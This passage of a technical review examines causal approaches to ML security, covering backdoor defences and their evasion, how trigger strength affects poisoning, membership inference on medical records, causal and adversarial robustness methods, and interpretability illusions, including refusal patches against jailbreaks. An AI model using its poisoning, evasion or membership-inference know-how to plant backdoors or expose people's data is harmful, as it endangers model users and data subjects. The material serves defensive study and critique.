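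An attacker who knew about CBD would therefore try to make the backdoor slower to learn. Zhang and colleagues simulated this by adding noise of up to 8 levels per pixel to the poisoned images. The attack succeeded 99.6% of the time without a defence but only 4.3% of the time against CBD, probably because noise designed for one network did not work on another with different random starting weights. Designing the noise against many networks at once might work better. CBD was also tested against a fairly small range of attacks. By comparison, the benchmark *BackdoorBench* (2024) covers 20 attacks and 32 defences in 11,492 pairings.

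### Repairing the responsible neurons

Someone who buys a finished model may be unable to retrain it. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, propose a method called CARE that changes only some of the network's weights:

1. Reconstruct a likely trigger from the model's behaviour.
2. Fix one neuron at a value β, run the network on many inputs, and average its score for the attacker's label. This estimates E[score | do(neuron = β)]. Repeat for every neuron under consideration.
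3. Select the 10% of neurons with the highest averages.
4. Search for changes to those neurons' weights that lower the attack's success rate while keeping accuracy high.

In three networks with a planted white-square trigger, CARE reduced the attack's success rate from over 98% to under 1% with almost no loss of accuracy. The same search was then run on neurons chosen in other ways, and the table shows how much of the attack's success each version removed.

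| Network | Chosen by CARE | Chosen by gradient | Chosen at random | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 100% | 1.7% | 0.5% | 39.0% |
| Handwritten digits | 98.7% | 10.6% | 9.4% | 52.2% |
| Clothing | 99.7% | 70.0% | 9.4% | 17.3% |

The comparison with randomly chosen neurons shows that the neurons found through interventions were much more useful to change than most. This kind of control would have strengthened the study of refusal neurons in language models. Changing all the weights may have done badly only because the search had many more weights to adjust in the same time.

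A neuron's gradient is the effect of changing that neuron very slightly while the rest of the network works as usual, so it describes an intervention. Sun and colleagues are therefore wrong to explain CARE's advantage over gradients by claiming that gradients reflect statistical correlations. CARE differs by making larger changes, which can reveal effects that a tiny change misses. Pruning a neuron and observing the result is also an intervention, although the review *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) contrasts causal repair with conventional methods such as fine-tuning and pruning, which it describes as relying mainly on correlations.

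The neurons CARE selects may not be the ones that carry the backdoor. Step 2 measures how strongly a neuron supports the attacker's label for any reason, so a neuron that helps the network recognise real dogs could rank highly. The success rates are also less certain than they look, for two reasons. Sun and colleagues measured them with the reconstructed trigger, which doesn't look exactly like the original, so the attacker's own white square might still work on a network that no longer responds to the reconstruction. By their description, they also used the test images to try out repairs during the search.

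### When a stronger trigger makes a weaker attack

Neither method deals with how strong the trigger should be. An attacker may have little control over its strength at test time, when it might be a sticker on a road sign, but he can make it as strong as he likes in the training data. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, beyond a certain point, a stronger trigger in the training data teaches the model a weaker association.

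Their model has two classes, +1 and −1, whose features follow normal distributions with different means and the same covariance. The attacker takes a share φ of the training set, all from class −1, adds αv to each example and changes its label to +1. Here v is the direction of the trigger and α its strength. The defender trains a linear classifier with weights θ, and the attack depends on how much weight the classifier puts on the trigger, v · θ. With squared loss and a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, this weight is approximately

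v · θ ≈ aα / (b + cα²)

where a, b and c are positive and don't depend on α. Take a = 0.28, b = 2 and c = 0.19. The weight is 0.13 at α = 1, rises to a peak of 0.23 at about α = 3.2, and is back to 0.13 at α = 10. When the trigger is very strong, even a small weight on it is enough to classify the poisoned examples as the attacker labelled them. At test time the trigger has its ordinary strength, and the small weight has little effect.

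Strong triggers also make the model more accurate on clean data. A poisoned example with a weak trigger is nearly an ordinary member of class −1 with the wrong label, which interferes with learning the real difference between the classes. With a strong trigger, the classifier can use the trigger to fit the wrong label and learn the classes mostly from the clean examples. Flynn and colleagues show that the gain depends on having limited data. When there are far more examples than features, the noise in the learned weights disappears, and so does most of the gain.

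A trigger is most damaging in the direction where the clean data vary least. All three effects appeared in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, although the proofs cover only linear classifiers and their extensions.

The confounder graph does not predict any of this. Its arrows are the same at every trigger strength, and a bolder trigger makes poisoned images easier to identify, which if anything suggests a stronger attack. An analyst could add α to the equation for X and make the model's weights an effect of the training data. The graph would then separate the attacker's two interventions, one on the training data at strength α and one on the test image at a fixed strength. But the peak comes from how the classifier fits its weights, so the analyst would still need Flynn and colleagues' calculation to find it.

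### Working out who was in the training data

Membership inference can reveal sensitive facts about the people in a training set. If a hospital trained a model on the records of HIV patients, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training set also learns that the person has HIV. The attack usually exploits overfitting, since models tend to have lower loss on the records they were trained on than on other records.

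Suppose losses range from 0 to 1 and the attacker guesses "member" with probability 1 − loss. If the average loss is 0.1 for members and 0.3 for non-members, he guesses "member" for 90% of members and 70% of non-members. The difference, 20 percentage points, is his advantage. It equals the gap between the two average losses, so this attacker has no advantage against a model whose average loss is the same for both groups.

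Tople, Sharma and Nori (2019), in *Alleviating Privacy Attacks via Causal Learning*, use this link to argue that causal models leak less. By a causal model they mean one that predicts the label only from its direct causes:

1. The distribution of the label given its direct causes stays the same when the distribution of the features changes.
2. The best causal model for the training population is therefore also the best causal model for a new one, which needn't be true of a model that uses every feature.
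3. In the worst case, the gap between loss on the training data and loss on new data is therefore no larger for the causal model.
4. The attacker's worst-case advantage is then no larger either, and with unlimited data it falls to zero.

A similar result holds for differential privacy, which limits how much adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output. For the same amount of added noise, a causal model's guarantee is at least as strong as a non-causal model's.

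The argument assumes that the modeler knows and has measured all of the label's direct causes. The proof about differential privacy also requires a loss that is strongly convex in the model's parameters, which generally rules out deep networks. Both results compare worst cases and allow a tie, so they don't imply that a causal model leaks less on any particular dataset.

Tople and colleagues generated data from four networks with known causal structure. Half of the records the attacker saw came from the training data, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the other half came from the same population, attacks on a neural network were right over 60% of the time with small training sets but no better than guessing with more than 10,000 records. When the researchers randomly altered the distribution of the features, leaving only the label's dependence on its causes unchanged, attacks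 on the neural network were right about 80% of the time with 50,000 records. Attacks on the causal model were right less than 60% of the time, falling to 50% with over 100,000 records.

Under the altered distribution, attacks on the neural network became more accurate as the training set grew. The causal account predicts this, but overfitting to a particular sample does not. If overfitting were the only problem, more data would have protected the network in both cases.

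But the comparison changed more than the choice of features. The causal model was a table of probabilities, while the other was a neural network with three hidden layers. A test on one dataset, Sachs, gives a fairer comparison by adding non-causal features to the causal model:

| Model | Attack accuracy | Prediction accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two causal features | 50% | 79% |
| Two causal and one non-causal | 52% | 75% |
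| Two causal and two non-causal | 61% | 68.8% |
| Neural network with all features | 76% | 73% |

Leakage rose with each non-causal feature added, but each one also made the model larger, and larger models overfit more easily. Adding the same number of extra causal features instead would have shown whether the leakage came from the non-causal features or from the model's size.

It is also debatable whether the 80% figure measures membership. If members come from one hospital and non-members from another with very different patients, an attacker can score well by recognising the hospital, perhaps from the records alone, without querying the model. The attacker would still not know which of the first hospital's patients were in the training set, and both models revealed almost nothing about that once they had enough data. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) treats "distributional membership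 inference" as a separate attack and finds that causal learning can protect against it.

The same issue affects an experiment with coloured digits. In the training images, colour usually matched the label, and in the test images it usually matched the wrong one. Ordinary training gave 87% accuracy on the training images and 16% on the test images, and the attack was right 66% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation, which looks for features that predict the label equally well in several environments, gave 70% and 69%, and the attack was right 53% of the time. An attacker who knew the correct labels could have done much better against the ordinary model by guessing "member" whenever its prediction was right. That guess would have been correct for 87% of members and 84% of non-members, mainly because the colours were switched in the test images.

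Invariant risk minimisation doesn't require a known causal graph, and later work has also moved away from requiring one. *The Connection between Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Privacy of ML Models* (2021) compares methods for generalising to new populations and concludes that capturing stable features is what protects against membership inference. A feature can be stable without causing the label. For example, a symptom may accompany a disease in every hospital even though the disease causes the symptom.

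Tople and colleagues' definition of a causal model excludes any model that predicts a cause from its effects. They acknowledge that predicting a disease may require its symptoms, which the definition does not allow. A classifier of handwritten digits would also have to ignore the image, because the image is an effect of the digit.

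## Do defences built on causal models withstand attack?

To protect privacy, Tople and colleagues relied on the stable relation between a label and its direct causes. Other researchers hope that this stability will also protect a model's predictions when an attacker changes its inputs. A theorem supports this hope, but only under conditions that attacks on images don't meet.

### The best predictor in the worst case

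Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015) study models that learn from several sources of data and then have to predict a target variable, Y, in a new one (*Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*). They call a set of features invariant if the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every source. The direct causes of Y form an invariant set if nobody intervenes on Y or changes the rule that produces it.

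Let 𝒫 contain every new distribution in which Y still depends on the invariant set in the same way. The other features may change however the attacker likes. The theorem is that the best predictor based on the invariant set alone solves

minimise over β: the maximum over P in 𝒫 of E_P[(Y − β · X)²]

A small example shows what this protects against. Let

Y := X + U and Z := Y + V

where X, U and V are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X is a cause of Y and Z is an effect. In the training data, the best prediction of Y is (X + Z)/2. The table compares its mean squared error with that of X alone.

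| What the attacker does to Z | Error using X and Z | Error using X alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| Reverses its relation to Y, so that Z := −Y + V | 3.5 | 1 |
| Sets it to 10 | 26.25 | 1 |

The main idea of the proof is that the attacker can always choose a distribution in which the other features add no information about Y beyond the invariant set. Under that distribution, no predictor has a lower error than the best predictor that uses only the invariant set. That predictor's error stays the same whatever the attacker does to the other features, so no other predictor can have a smaller worst-case error.

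Bühlmann (2018), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, states the result for direct causes and traces the idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. The result holds when the intervention doesn't act directly on Y or change the mechanism that leads from the causes to Y.

The theorem also allows the attacker to intervene on the causes of Y, provided that Y changes in response. It therefore covers a loan applicant who finds a better-paid job, but not one who lies about her income on the form.

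The invariance must also hold in the new data, and nobody can check this in advance. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call this a strong assumption, but doubt that anyone could prove useful results without a similar one.

Finding the causes is also hard. Bühlmann describes a method, invariant causal prediction, that tests sets of features for invariance across the training sources and keeps only the features common to every set that passes. Researchers applied it to 6,170 yeast genes, using measurements from 1,479 single-gene deletion experiments. It found eight causal links, and held-out experiments confirmed six of them as strong effects. This caution is less useful to a defender than to a biologist who wants few false leads, because a predictor that omits some of the causes may not be invariant.

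### What the theorem recommends for images

If a writer's intention to draw a 7 produces the image, every pixel is an effect of the label. No observed feature causes the label, so the only feature set guaranteed to be invariant is the empty set. The safe predictor therefore ignores the image and always gives the same answer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, it would be right 10% of the time.

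The recommendation is reasonable given what the attacker may do. An attacker who can set every pixel to any value can replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and a classifier that relied on the pixels would be wrong.

Suppose instead that an annotator looks at the photograph and then chooses a label, so that the pixels cause the label. The invariant set now contains every pixel, and the theorem implies that the label should be predicted from the whole image, which is already the aim of ordinary training. Ordinary training still fails because the theorem assumes the relation between image and label is known, whereas a network learns it from a limited sample and can get it wrong for images unlike those in the sample. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by assuming the relation is linear, so a model that has learned it in one region has learned it everywhere.

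Neither way of drawing the graph gives a defender a better image classifier. The theorem doesn't help with the two-feature spam filter either. Both features are effects of the class, so guarding against every intervention on them would mean ignoring both.

To keep using the link, the defender has to state which features the attacker can change. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) separates changeable features from stable ones, then computes the worst-case loss for each subset of the stable features. It proves that the attacker does the most damage by making the changeable features a deterministic function of their direct causes. The spammers in the example follow such a rule by adding business wording to every spam message. The defender can then choose the subset with the smallest worst-case loss. That subset may include effects of the label.

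### Limiting the size of the intervention

A defender can also keep useful features by limiting how far the attacker can move them. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, develop this idea for linear models. Their method needs an anchor, a variable A that affects the data but that nothing else in the system affects, such as which laboratory collected each sample. Let r = Y − bX be the prediction error with coefficient b. Anchor regression chooses b to minimise

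E[(r − E[r | A])²] + γ · E[(E[r | A])²]

The first term is the part of the error that the anchor doesn't explain, and the second is the part it does. Raising γ puts more weight on errors that vary with the anchor. The method is ordinary regression when γ = 1, and it approaches the instrumental-variable estimate as γ grows without limit. The main theorem is that the sum of the two terms equals the largest mean squared error under shifts of the variables up to a strength set by γ.

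One of their examples has a hidden common cause H:

X := A + H + U_X and Y := X + 2H + U_Y

A is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and H and the two noise terms are independent with variance 1. The causal effect of X on Y is 1. Ordinary regression gives 1.67, because it also picks up the influence of H. If someone now replaces A with a fixed shift in X, the equations give these mean squared errors:

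| Coefficient | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2.24 | Shift of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression, 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.44 | 14.33 |
| Anchor regression with γ = 5, 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.43 | 6.06 |
| Causal effect, 1 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The causal coefficient has the same error however large the shift is, but it is the best of the three only for shifts larger than about 3.5. Anchor regression with γ = 5 has the smallest possible worst-case error for shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24). *Distributional Anchor Regression* (2021) likewise notes that causal models often predict poorly when the perturbations are limited in size.

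The causal coefficient can also be the wrong choice against large shifts. Rothenhäusler and colleagues give an example in which the shift affects the hidden cause H instead of X, and the causal coefficient does worse than both ordinary and anchor regression at every strength. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) extends anchor regression to interventions on the noise terms. The resulting coefficients approach the causal ones as the permitted strength grows, but only if the interventions in the training data were varied enough and did not affect Y directly.

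Anchor regression protects against shifts of bounded strength, but only in directions in which the anchor already moved the training data. An attack with a limit on each pixel is also bounded, but a gradient attack changes the input in whichever direction the model is most sensitive to. The theorem also requires the shift to be independent of the noise in each case, whereas PGD computes each perturbation from the individual image.

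An attacker who chooses how to change an input can move a model's output much further than random changes of similar size. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If a linear model gives each value a weight of 0.01, random changes with a standard deviation of 8 levels out of 255 typically move the output by about 0.017. An attacker who can change each value by at most 8 levels, and who picks the sign of every change, can move it by 0.96. Rothenhäusler and colleagues note that when the changes are independent random noise, the best protection is a penalty on the squared weights, which statisticians have long used without any causal model.

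### Classifiers that model how the image arose

Some defences keep the anti-causal graph and try to use it better. A generative classifier learns how each class produces images, P(x | y), and uses Bayes' rule to find which class best accounts for a given image. Zhang, Zhang and Li built deep CAMA on this principle and tested it mostly on handwritten digits. Its graph includes the manipulable causes M described earlier, so the model can attribute part of an odd-looking image to a manipulation instead of to the label.

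A generative classifier isn't robust just because it follows the causal direction. Suppose the positive and negative classes are equally common and produce two independent, normally distributed features. The first averages 1 or −1, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages 0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Applying Bayes' rule to the correct model gives

log-odds of the positive class = 2x₁ + 20x₂

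A typical positive case, with feature values of 1 and 0.1, has log-odds of 4, or a probability of 98%. An attacker who lowers each feature by 0.2 reduces the log-odds to −0.4, so the classifier picks the wrong class. This happens even though the classifier has learned the mechanism perfectly and both features are real effects of the label. The second feature varies so little that a small change in it counts as strong evidence.

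Having the classifier refuse inputs that are improbable under every class wouldn't help here, because about 20% of ordinary negative cases lie at least as far from the centre of their class as the altered input does. To resist the attack, the model would have to allow for the possibility that someone moved the second feature, and it would then give that feature less weight. Deep CAMA can do this through its variable M, but only for the manipulations it covers, which don't include attacks that depend on the class.

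### Adversarial training with a term for style

In *CausalAdv*, Zhang and colleagues start from the graph in which content determines the label and style does not. They want the relation between style and label to be the same in attacked images as in clean ones. In simplified form, their method minimises

ℓ(h(X + E), Y) + γ · ℓ(h(X), Y) + λ · [ℓ(g(s(X + E)), Y) + β · ℓ(g(s(X)), Y)]

Here E is the perturbation an attack found, h is the classifier, and ℓ is its loss. The function s estimates an image's style, and g is a second classifier that predicts the label from that estimate. The weights γ and λ control how much the clean images and the style terms count.

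Zhang and colleagues point out that setting both weights to zero leaves only ℓ(h(X + E), Y), which is the standard adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues' first variant, CausalAdv-M, adds the style terms to this training. Their second, CausalAdv-T, adds them to TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the network when its prediction for an attacked image differs from its prediction for the clean one.

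Images don't come with style labels, so the method has to estimate style. It takes the network's internal representation of the image and keeps the part at right angles to the directions that h uses to predict the label. If the representation is normally distributed, this makes the style estimate independent of the content estimate.

The training then rewards g for predicting the label from the style estimate. In the graph, the label cannot be predicted from style alone, so when g succeeds, the estimate must contain some content. The extra terms might help simply because they make a second part of the network learn to classify attacked images. Training a second classifier on an arbitrary part of the representation would test this.

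The first two columns of results below are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, at the best point in training. The last column is for a larger network attacked with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 levels.

| Training method | Clean images | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack, larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 83.56% | 51.92% | 49.58% |
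| CausalAdv-M | 80.42% | 54.44% | 51.56% |
| TRADES | 81.39% | 53.64% | 52.46% |
| CausalAdv-T | 81.22% | 54.55% | 54.09% |

The style terms improved both kinds of training. With ordinary adversarial training, they raised accuracy under PGD by 2.5 percentage points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 3.1. Under AutoAttack, however, switching from adversarial training to TRADES, which does not use a causal graph, helped more than adding the style terms.

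Some of the improvement under PGD also depends on choices that don't follow from the causal argument. Zhang and colleagues derived their formula for a linear g, which gave 53.36% accuracy under PGD. Replacing the linear g with a small neural network raised accuracy to the 54.44% in the table. They also simplified the loss they had derived, and the original version gave 52.98%.

The gain was larger at the end of training. Adversarially trained networks often become less robust if training goes on too long, even while they improve on attacked training images. Robustness fell from 51.92% at its best to 46.38% at the end with ordinary adversarial training, but only from 54.44% to 51.82% with CausalAdv-M. This helps someone who doesn't know when to stop training, though any term that makes the training data harder to memorise might have the same effect.

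### Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

A defence can score well because the attack was weak. In gradient masking, a model has no useful gradient for the attack to follow, as with the neural networks in the PDF experiment. Defences can cause this by accident, for instance by adding a step that rounds its input or makes random choices. An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence and tries to get around such obstacles.

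This kind of test is especially important for generative classifiers. If a model classifies an image by searching for the causes that best reproduce it, an attacker may struggle to compute a gradient through the search. The attack could then fail even though a small change to the image would fool the model.

Gradient masking leaves some signs. A one-step attack may do better than an iterative one, or an attack built on a substitute model may do better than one that uses the model's own gradients. Zhang and colleagues looked for these signs in CausalAdv-M, using the network from the end of training:

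| Attack | Accuracy of CausalAdv-M |
|---|---|
| None | 83.72% |
| PGD without access to the model | 83.65% |
| One-step attack | 59.17% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 51.82% |
| PGD, 20 steps, adapted to the defence | 51.68% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 48.05% |

The order is as hoped, but two of the comparisons are weak. The attack without access to the model lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points, so almost any white-box attack would have beaten it. The adapted attack added the style terms to the loss that PGD maximises. This adaptation lowered accuracy by 0.14 points, whereas running the ordinary attack for 100 steps lowered it by 3.8, yet Zhang and colleagues conclude from the adapted attack's result that the method is "genuinely robust".

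The adapted attack unsurprisingly added little, because CausalAdv uses the second classifier, g, in training but not for the final prediction. So an attacker gains nothing by fooling g, and ordinary white-box attacks already test the whole defence. The AutoAttack scores are the best evidence that CausalAdv improves robustness, by about 2 points over adversarial training and 1.6 over TRADES.

AutoAttack can miss weaknesses too. MeanSparse, which is not a causal defence, takes an adversarially trained network and suppresses small deviations of its internal features from their average. According to RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, the resulting network scored 75.28% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. A modified attack that used a smooth approximation of the suppression step to compute gradients lowered the score to 73.10%. The network without MeanSparse scores 73.71%, so the apparent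 gain of 1.6 points became a loss of 0.6.

*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) presents a more recent causal method, HICAT. Its tests include attacks of up to 500 steps, and the paper presents HICAT's steady accuracy under longer attacks as a sign that the network relies less on non-robust features. But accuracy could also hold steady because the gradient is uninformative, in which case 500 steps may be no more effective than 10. HICAT's scores under AutoAttack are better evidence, because AutoAttack includes an attack that uses no gradients.

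*Auto-ART* (2026) automates some of this checking. Before it tests a model's robustness, it looks for signs of gradient masking, such as an unexpected gap in success rate between attacks with and without access to the model. It also measures the size of a change to the input in several ways, because a model that withstands many tiny changes to pixels may fail against a few large ones.

### The same benchmark today

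CausalAdv's scores on CIFAR-10 are now far below the best. In April 2026, the most robust model listed on RobustBench came from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). Its accuracy was 73.71% under attacks with changes of up to 8 levels, almost 20 points higher than CausalAdv-T's, and 93.68% on clean images.

That model was trained with the TRADES loss, using ten steps of PGD to attack each training image, so its objective is close to that of CausalAdv-T without the style terms. The network is much larger, and it was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The published recipe has no causal graph and does not treat style separately.

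HICAT's AutoAttack score also depends on the amount of data, rising from 55.38% with 5,000 additional images to 61.32% with 200,000. An earlier method without the causal term reached 61.38% on the same type of network, but used 100 million additional images and trained for 20 times as many epochs. If the two results are comparable, HICAT needs far less data and computing. Measuring how much of this saving comes from the causal term would require training the same network on the same 200,000 images without it.

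Faster training methods have also come close to the scores of older causal defences. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18, using a fast form of adversarial training that avoids computing multi-step attacks. CausalAdv-M scored about one point more with a larger network.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 98 robust CIFAR-10 models from 2018 to 2024 with ordinarily trained networks. The robust models average 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, close to CausalAdv-T's score. Their accuracy on clean images is 7.6 percentage points lower than that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. Even the ten most robust models, which average 93.65% on clean images, are almost 6 points behind the best ordinary network. The 3.1 points of clean accuracy that ResNet-18 lost with CausalAdv-M were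 in addition to what it had already lost through adversarial training.

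## When can a causal explanation support a security claim?

The best evidence that CausalAdv improves security is its accuracy under AutoAttack, which can be measured without a causal graph. But a security claim is usually that a whole class of attacks will fail, including attacks nobody has tried. Supporting such a claim requires a reason to expect the results to hold beyond the tests, which a causal explanation can provide.

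In the graph of the two-feature spam filter, no arrow runs from business wording to the link or to the class. This assumption is explicit, so a critic can dispute it. The graph also predicts how the filters will perform on messages unlike the training data. If spammers add business wording to all their spam, the two-feature filter's detection rate will fall from 90% to zero, while the link-only filter will still catch 80%. If someone tried this and the link-only filter started missing more spam, the graph would be wrong. An attack could not refute the two-feature filter's 90% accuracy in the same way, because that figure covers only ordinary mail.

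### Robust agents and causal models

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that does well under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. An agent here is anything that makes decisions, including a classifier, and its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy. If its regret is zero under every change in the set, one can recover the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that affect its utility from its decisions. If its regret is small, the recovered probabilities contain errors roughly proportional to the regret, and weak causal links may be missed.

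The proof finds the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Suppose a filter has to block or deliver a message without seeing it, and scores 1 for a correct decision and 0 for an error. Let q be the probability that a message is spam if someone inserts a link, P(spam | do(L = 1)). We tell the filter that someone has inserted a link with probability p, and has otherwise swapped the message for a legitimate one. Blocking is then correct with probability pq, so the best filter starts blocking when pq passes one half. If it switches at p = 0.625, q must be 0.8. In the graph where links don't make messages spam, q would be 0.5, so the best filter would deliver the message at every p below 1.

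Richens and Everitt's theorem requires low regret under all local interventions on the environment's variables, and under random mixtures of them. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores the other variables, such as setting it to a constant. The theorem also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the environment that determines its utility, and that the best decision depends on how the environment behaves. Even under these conditions, a few finely tuned environments are exceptions. Robustness to small pixel changes covers only a small part of the required interventions, so the theorem doesn't imply that an adversarially trained image classifier has learned a causal model. Richens and Everitt expect that narrower robustness would still require some causal knowledge.

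A system with a causal model isn't necessarily secure. A complete causal model is provably enough to work out the best policy for any soft intervention on its variables, but only if one knows which intervention took place, and attackers don't reveal this. The generative classifier with two features had learned its mechanism perfectly and still misclassified an altered input, because it assumed that nobody had changed the features. The attacker may also change something the model leaves out, such as the camera. The result also assumes that the system's decisions don't affect its environment, which is false if the attacker adapts his inputs to the system's answers.

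### When two graphs fit the same data

Researchers usually assume the causal graph, as the rival graphs for photographs illustrate, and they may be unable to tell from data which candidate is correct. In the spam example, half of all messages are spam, and links occur in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate mail. These figures fit a graph in which being spam causes a message to contain a link. They fit equally well if containing a link causes a message to be spam. Half of all messages would then contain a link, and spam would make up 80% of those and 20% of the rest. Both graphs give the same frequency for every combination of spam and link, so researchers cannot tell them apart by collecting more ordinary mail.

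The two graphs predict different results from interventions. If someone removed every link, half of the mail would still be spam under the first graph, but only 20% under the second. Removing links would therefore reduce spam under the second graph, but under the first it would only help spam evade detection. Richens and Everitt note that a classifier's designer faces the same problem, because the joint distribution of features and labels is generally not enough to determine which causes which. They also cite the causal hierarchy theorem, by which observational data are almost never enough to answer every question about interventions.

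Data from changed conditions can show whether spam causes links or links cause spam. Suppose 80% of spam and 20% of other messages contain links, and then a new campaign raises the share of spam from 50% to 70% and changes nothing else. If spam causes links, the share of messages with links should rise from 50% to 62% (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). If links cause spam, it should stay at 50%. The defender could check this without labelling any of the new messages, but would have to know that the campaign hadn't changed how spammers write.

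The defender can also test part of the claim without the graph, by running the filter on a message with business wording to see whether the filter delivers it. The defender needs the graph to establish that the message is still spam and that adding the wording doesn't change its other features. If several graphs remain possible, the defender can still rely on conclusions that hold under all of them.

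### Choosing the variables inside a network

Inside a trained network the graph is known, because the weights give every equation. But those equations relate thousands of numbers, while an explanation refers to variables such as "this request is harmful", and the analyst has to decide where in the network such a variable is. Causal abstraction is a way to test the choice by comparing the network with a simpler algorithm:

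1. Propose an algorithm with an intermediate variable.
2. Choose a reversible map that converts a layer's activations into new coordinates, and assign some of these to the variable.
3. Run the network on two inputs, and replace those coordinates in the first run with their values from the second.
4. Convert back to activations, finish the run, and check whether the output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap.

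The share of matches measures how well the algorithm describes the network. Researchers usually train the map to maximize this share.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map between a network's activations and an algorithm's variables can be any reversible function, almost any network matches any algorithm for the task. They assume that the set of possible inputs is countable, that no layer loses information about the input, and that every layer has activations that lead to each possible output. The network must also solve the task and have room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. Under these assumptions, each pattern of activations belongs to a single input, so a sufficiently complex map can recognise the input, carry out the algorithm, and choose activations that produce the required output. With such a map, a perfect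 match doesn't show that the network carries out the algorithm.

They also trained such maps on language models, using a task in which a sentence introduces two people, says that one of them gave something, and stops where the other's name should come next. Flexible maps reached 100% agreement with an algorithm for this task even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. Linear maps came close to perfect agreement only on a fully trained model.

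This suggests allowing only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that no pretrained large language model is known to use a non-linear representation for a causal variable. That is weak evidence that none does, since most researchers have searched with linear methods. Testing the map on new cases also helps. The flexible map did poorly when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it hadn't been trained on.

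Linear maps can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding a neuron to a language model that records whether a sentence's subject is a man or a woman. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it doesn't affect the model's behavior. But a linear map can combine it with the direction that makes verbs singular or plural. Swapping the combined value between sentences then makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the model writes "is" or "are". The researchers found similar false features in tests of grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, and conclude that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary but not sufficient. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) likewise notes that such a match doesn't establish where in a network each variable is represented.

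### Patching that creates a mechanism

Replacing activations in one run with those from another is called activation patching, and researchers often patch a single direction instead of a whole layer. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give a small example of how this can mislead. Their network has three hidden units and returns its input unchanged:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃

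Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first records the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

An input of 3 gives hidden values of (3, 0, 3). Patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes them to (4, 1, 3), so the output is 2 × 1 + 3 = 5. This is the output the network would give for an input of 5, although these two units normally contribute nothing to the output. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output, but patching along the direction between them uses the difference in the first unit to activate the second.

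The same effect appeared in GPT-2 Small on a similar task with names. Patching one direction in a layer reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7% on average. With the part of the direction that can't affect the output removed, the reduction fell to 13.5%, and patching the whole layer slightly increased the preference. Patching a direction in the stream of activations that passes between layers instead reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to reverse it on average, and patching the whole stream also reversed it.

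Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that Makelov et al.'s definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the coordinates of their small network would make the misleading direction look like the real one. They argue that this defense wouldn't hold for illusions in practice, where such a rotation would have to mix activations from different parts of the model.

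The same caution applies to jailbreaks, since a patch can restore refusal without reversing what the jailbreak did. Such a patch may still help a defender. But if it works through a causal path that the jailbreak didn't affect, an attacker might succeed even after the defender has secured that path.

### Average effects and worst cases

Average causal effects suit medicine because diseases don't choose the patients on whom a treatment works worst. An attacker does look for the worst case. Suppose the threat model permits 100 changes to an input, and exactly one of them flips the classifier's output. If effect(a) is 1 when change a flips the output and 0 otherwise, then

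average effect = (1/100) · Σ effect(a) = 0.01

worst-case effect = max effect(a) = 1

If exactly one of the 100 possible changes is harmful, a tester who tries 20 at random will miss it 80% of the time, while an attacker who can try all 100 will always find it.

Effects in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. If adding a word raises the spam score of half of all messages by 2 and lowers the other half by 2, its average effect is zero. A spammer can still add the word to the messages whose scores it lowers. The regret in Richens and Everitt's theorem is also an average over cases. A filter could have a regret of 0.01 by making the best decision on 99% of messages and the wrong one on the rest. If a spammer then sent thousands of copies of a message from that 1%, the filter's regret on the new mail would be far higher.

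Structural causal models do not require averaging, however. The same model that gives the average effect also gives the effect of each change on each case, so an analyst can look for the largest effect instead. But as with robust accuracy, the set of permitted changes is usually too large to check completely, so a search gives only a lower limit on the worst-case effect.

### Attacks on the explanation

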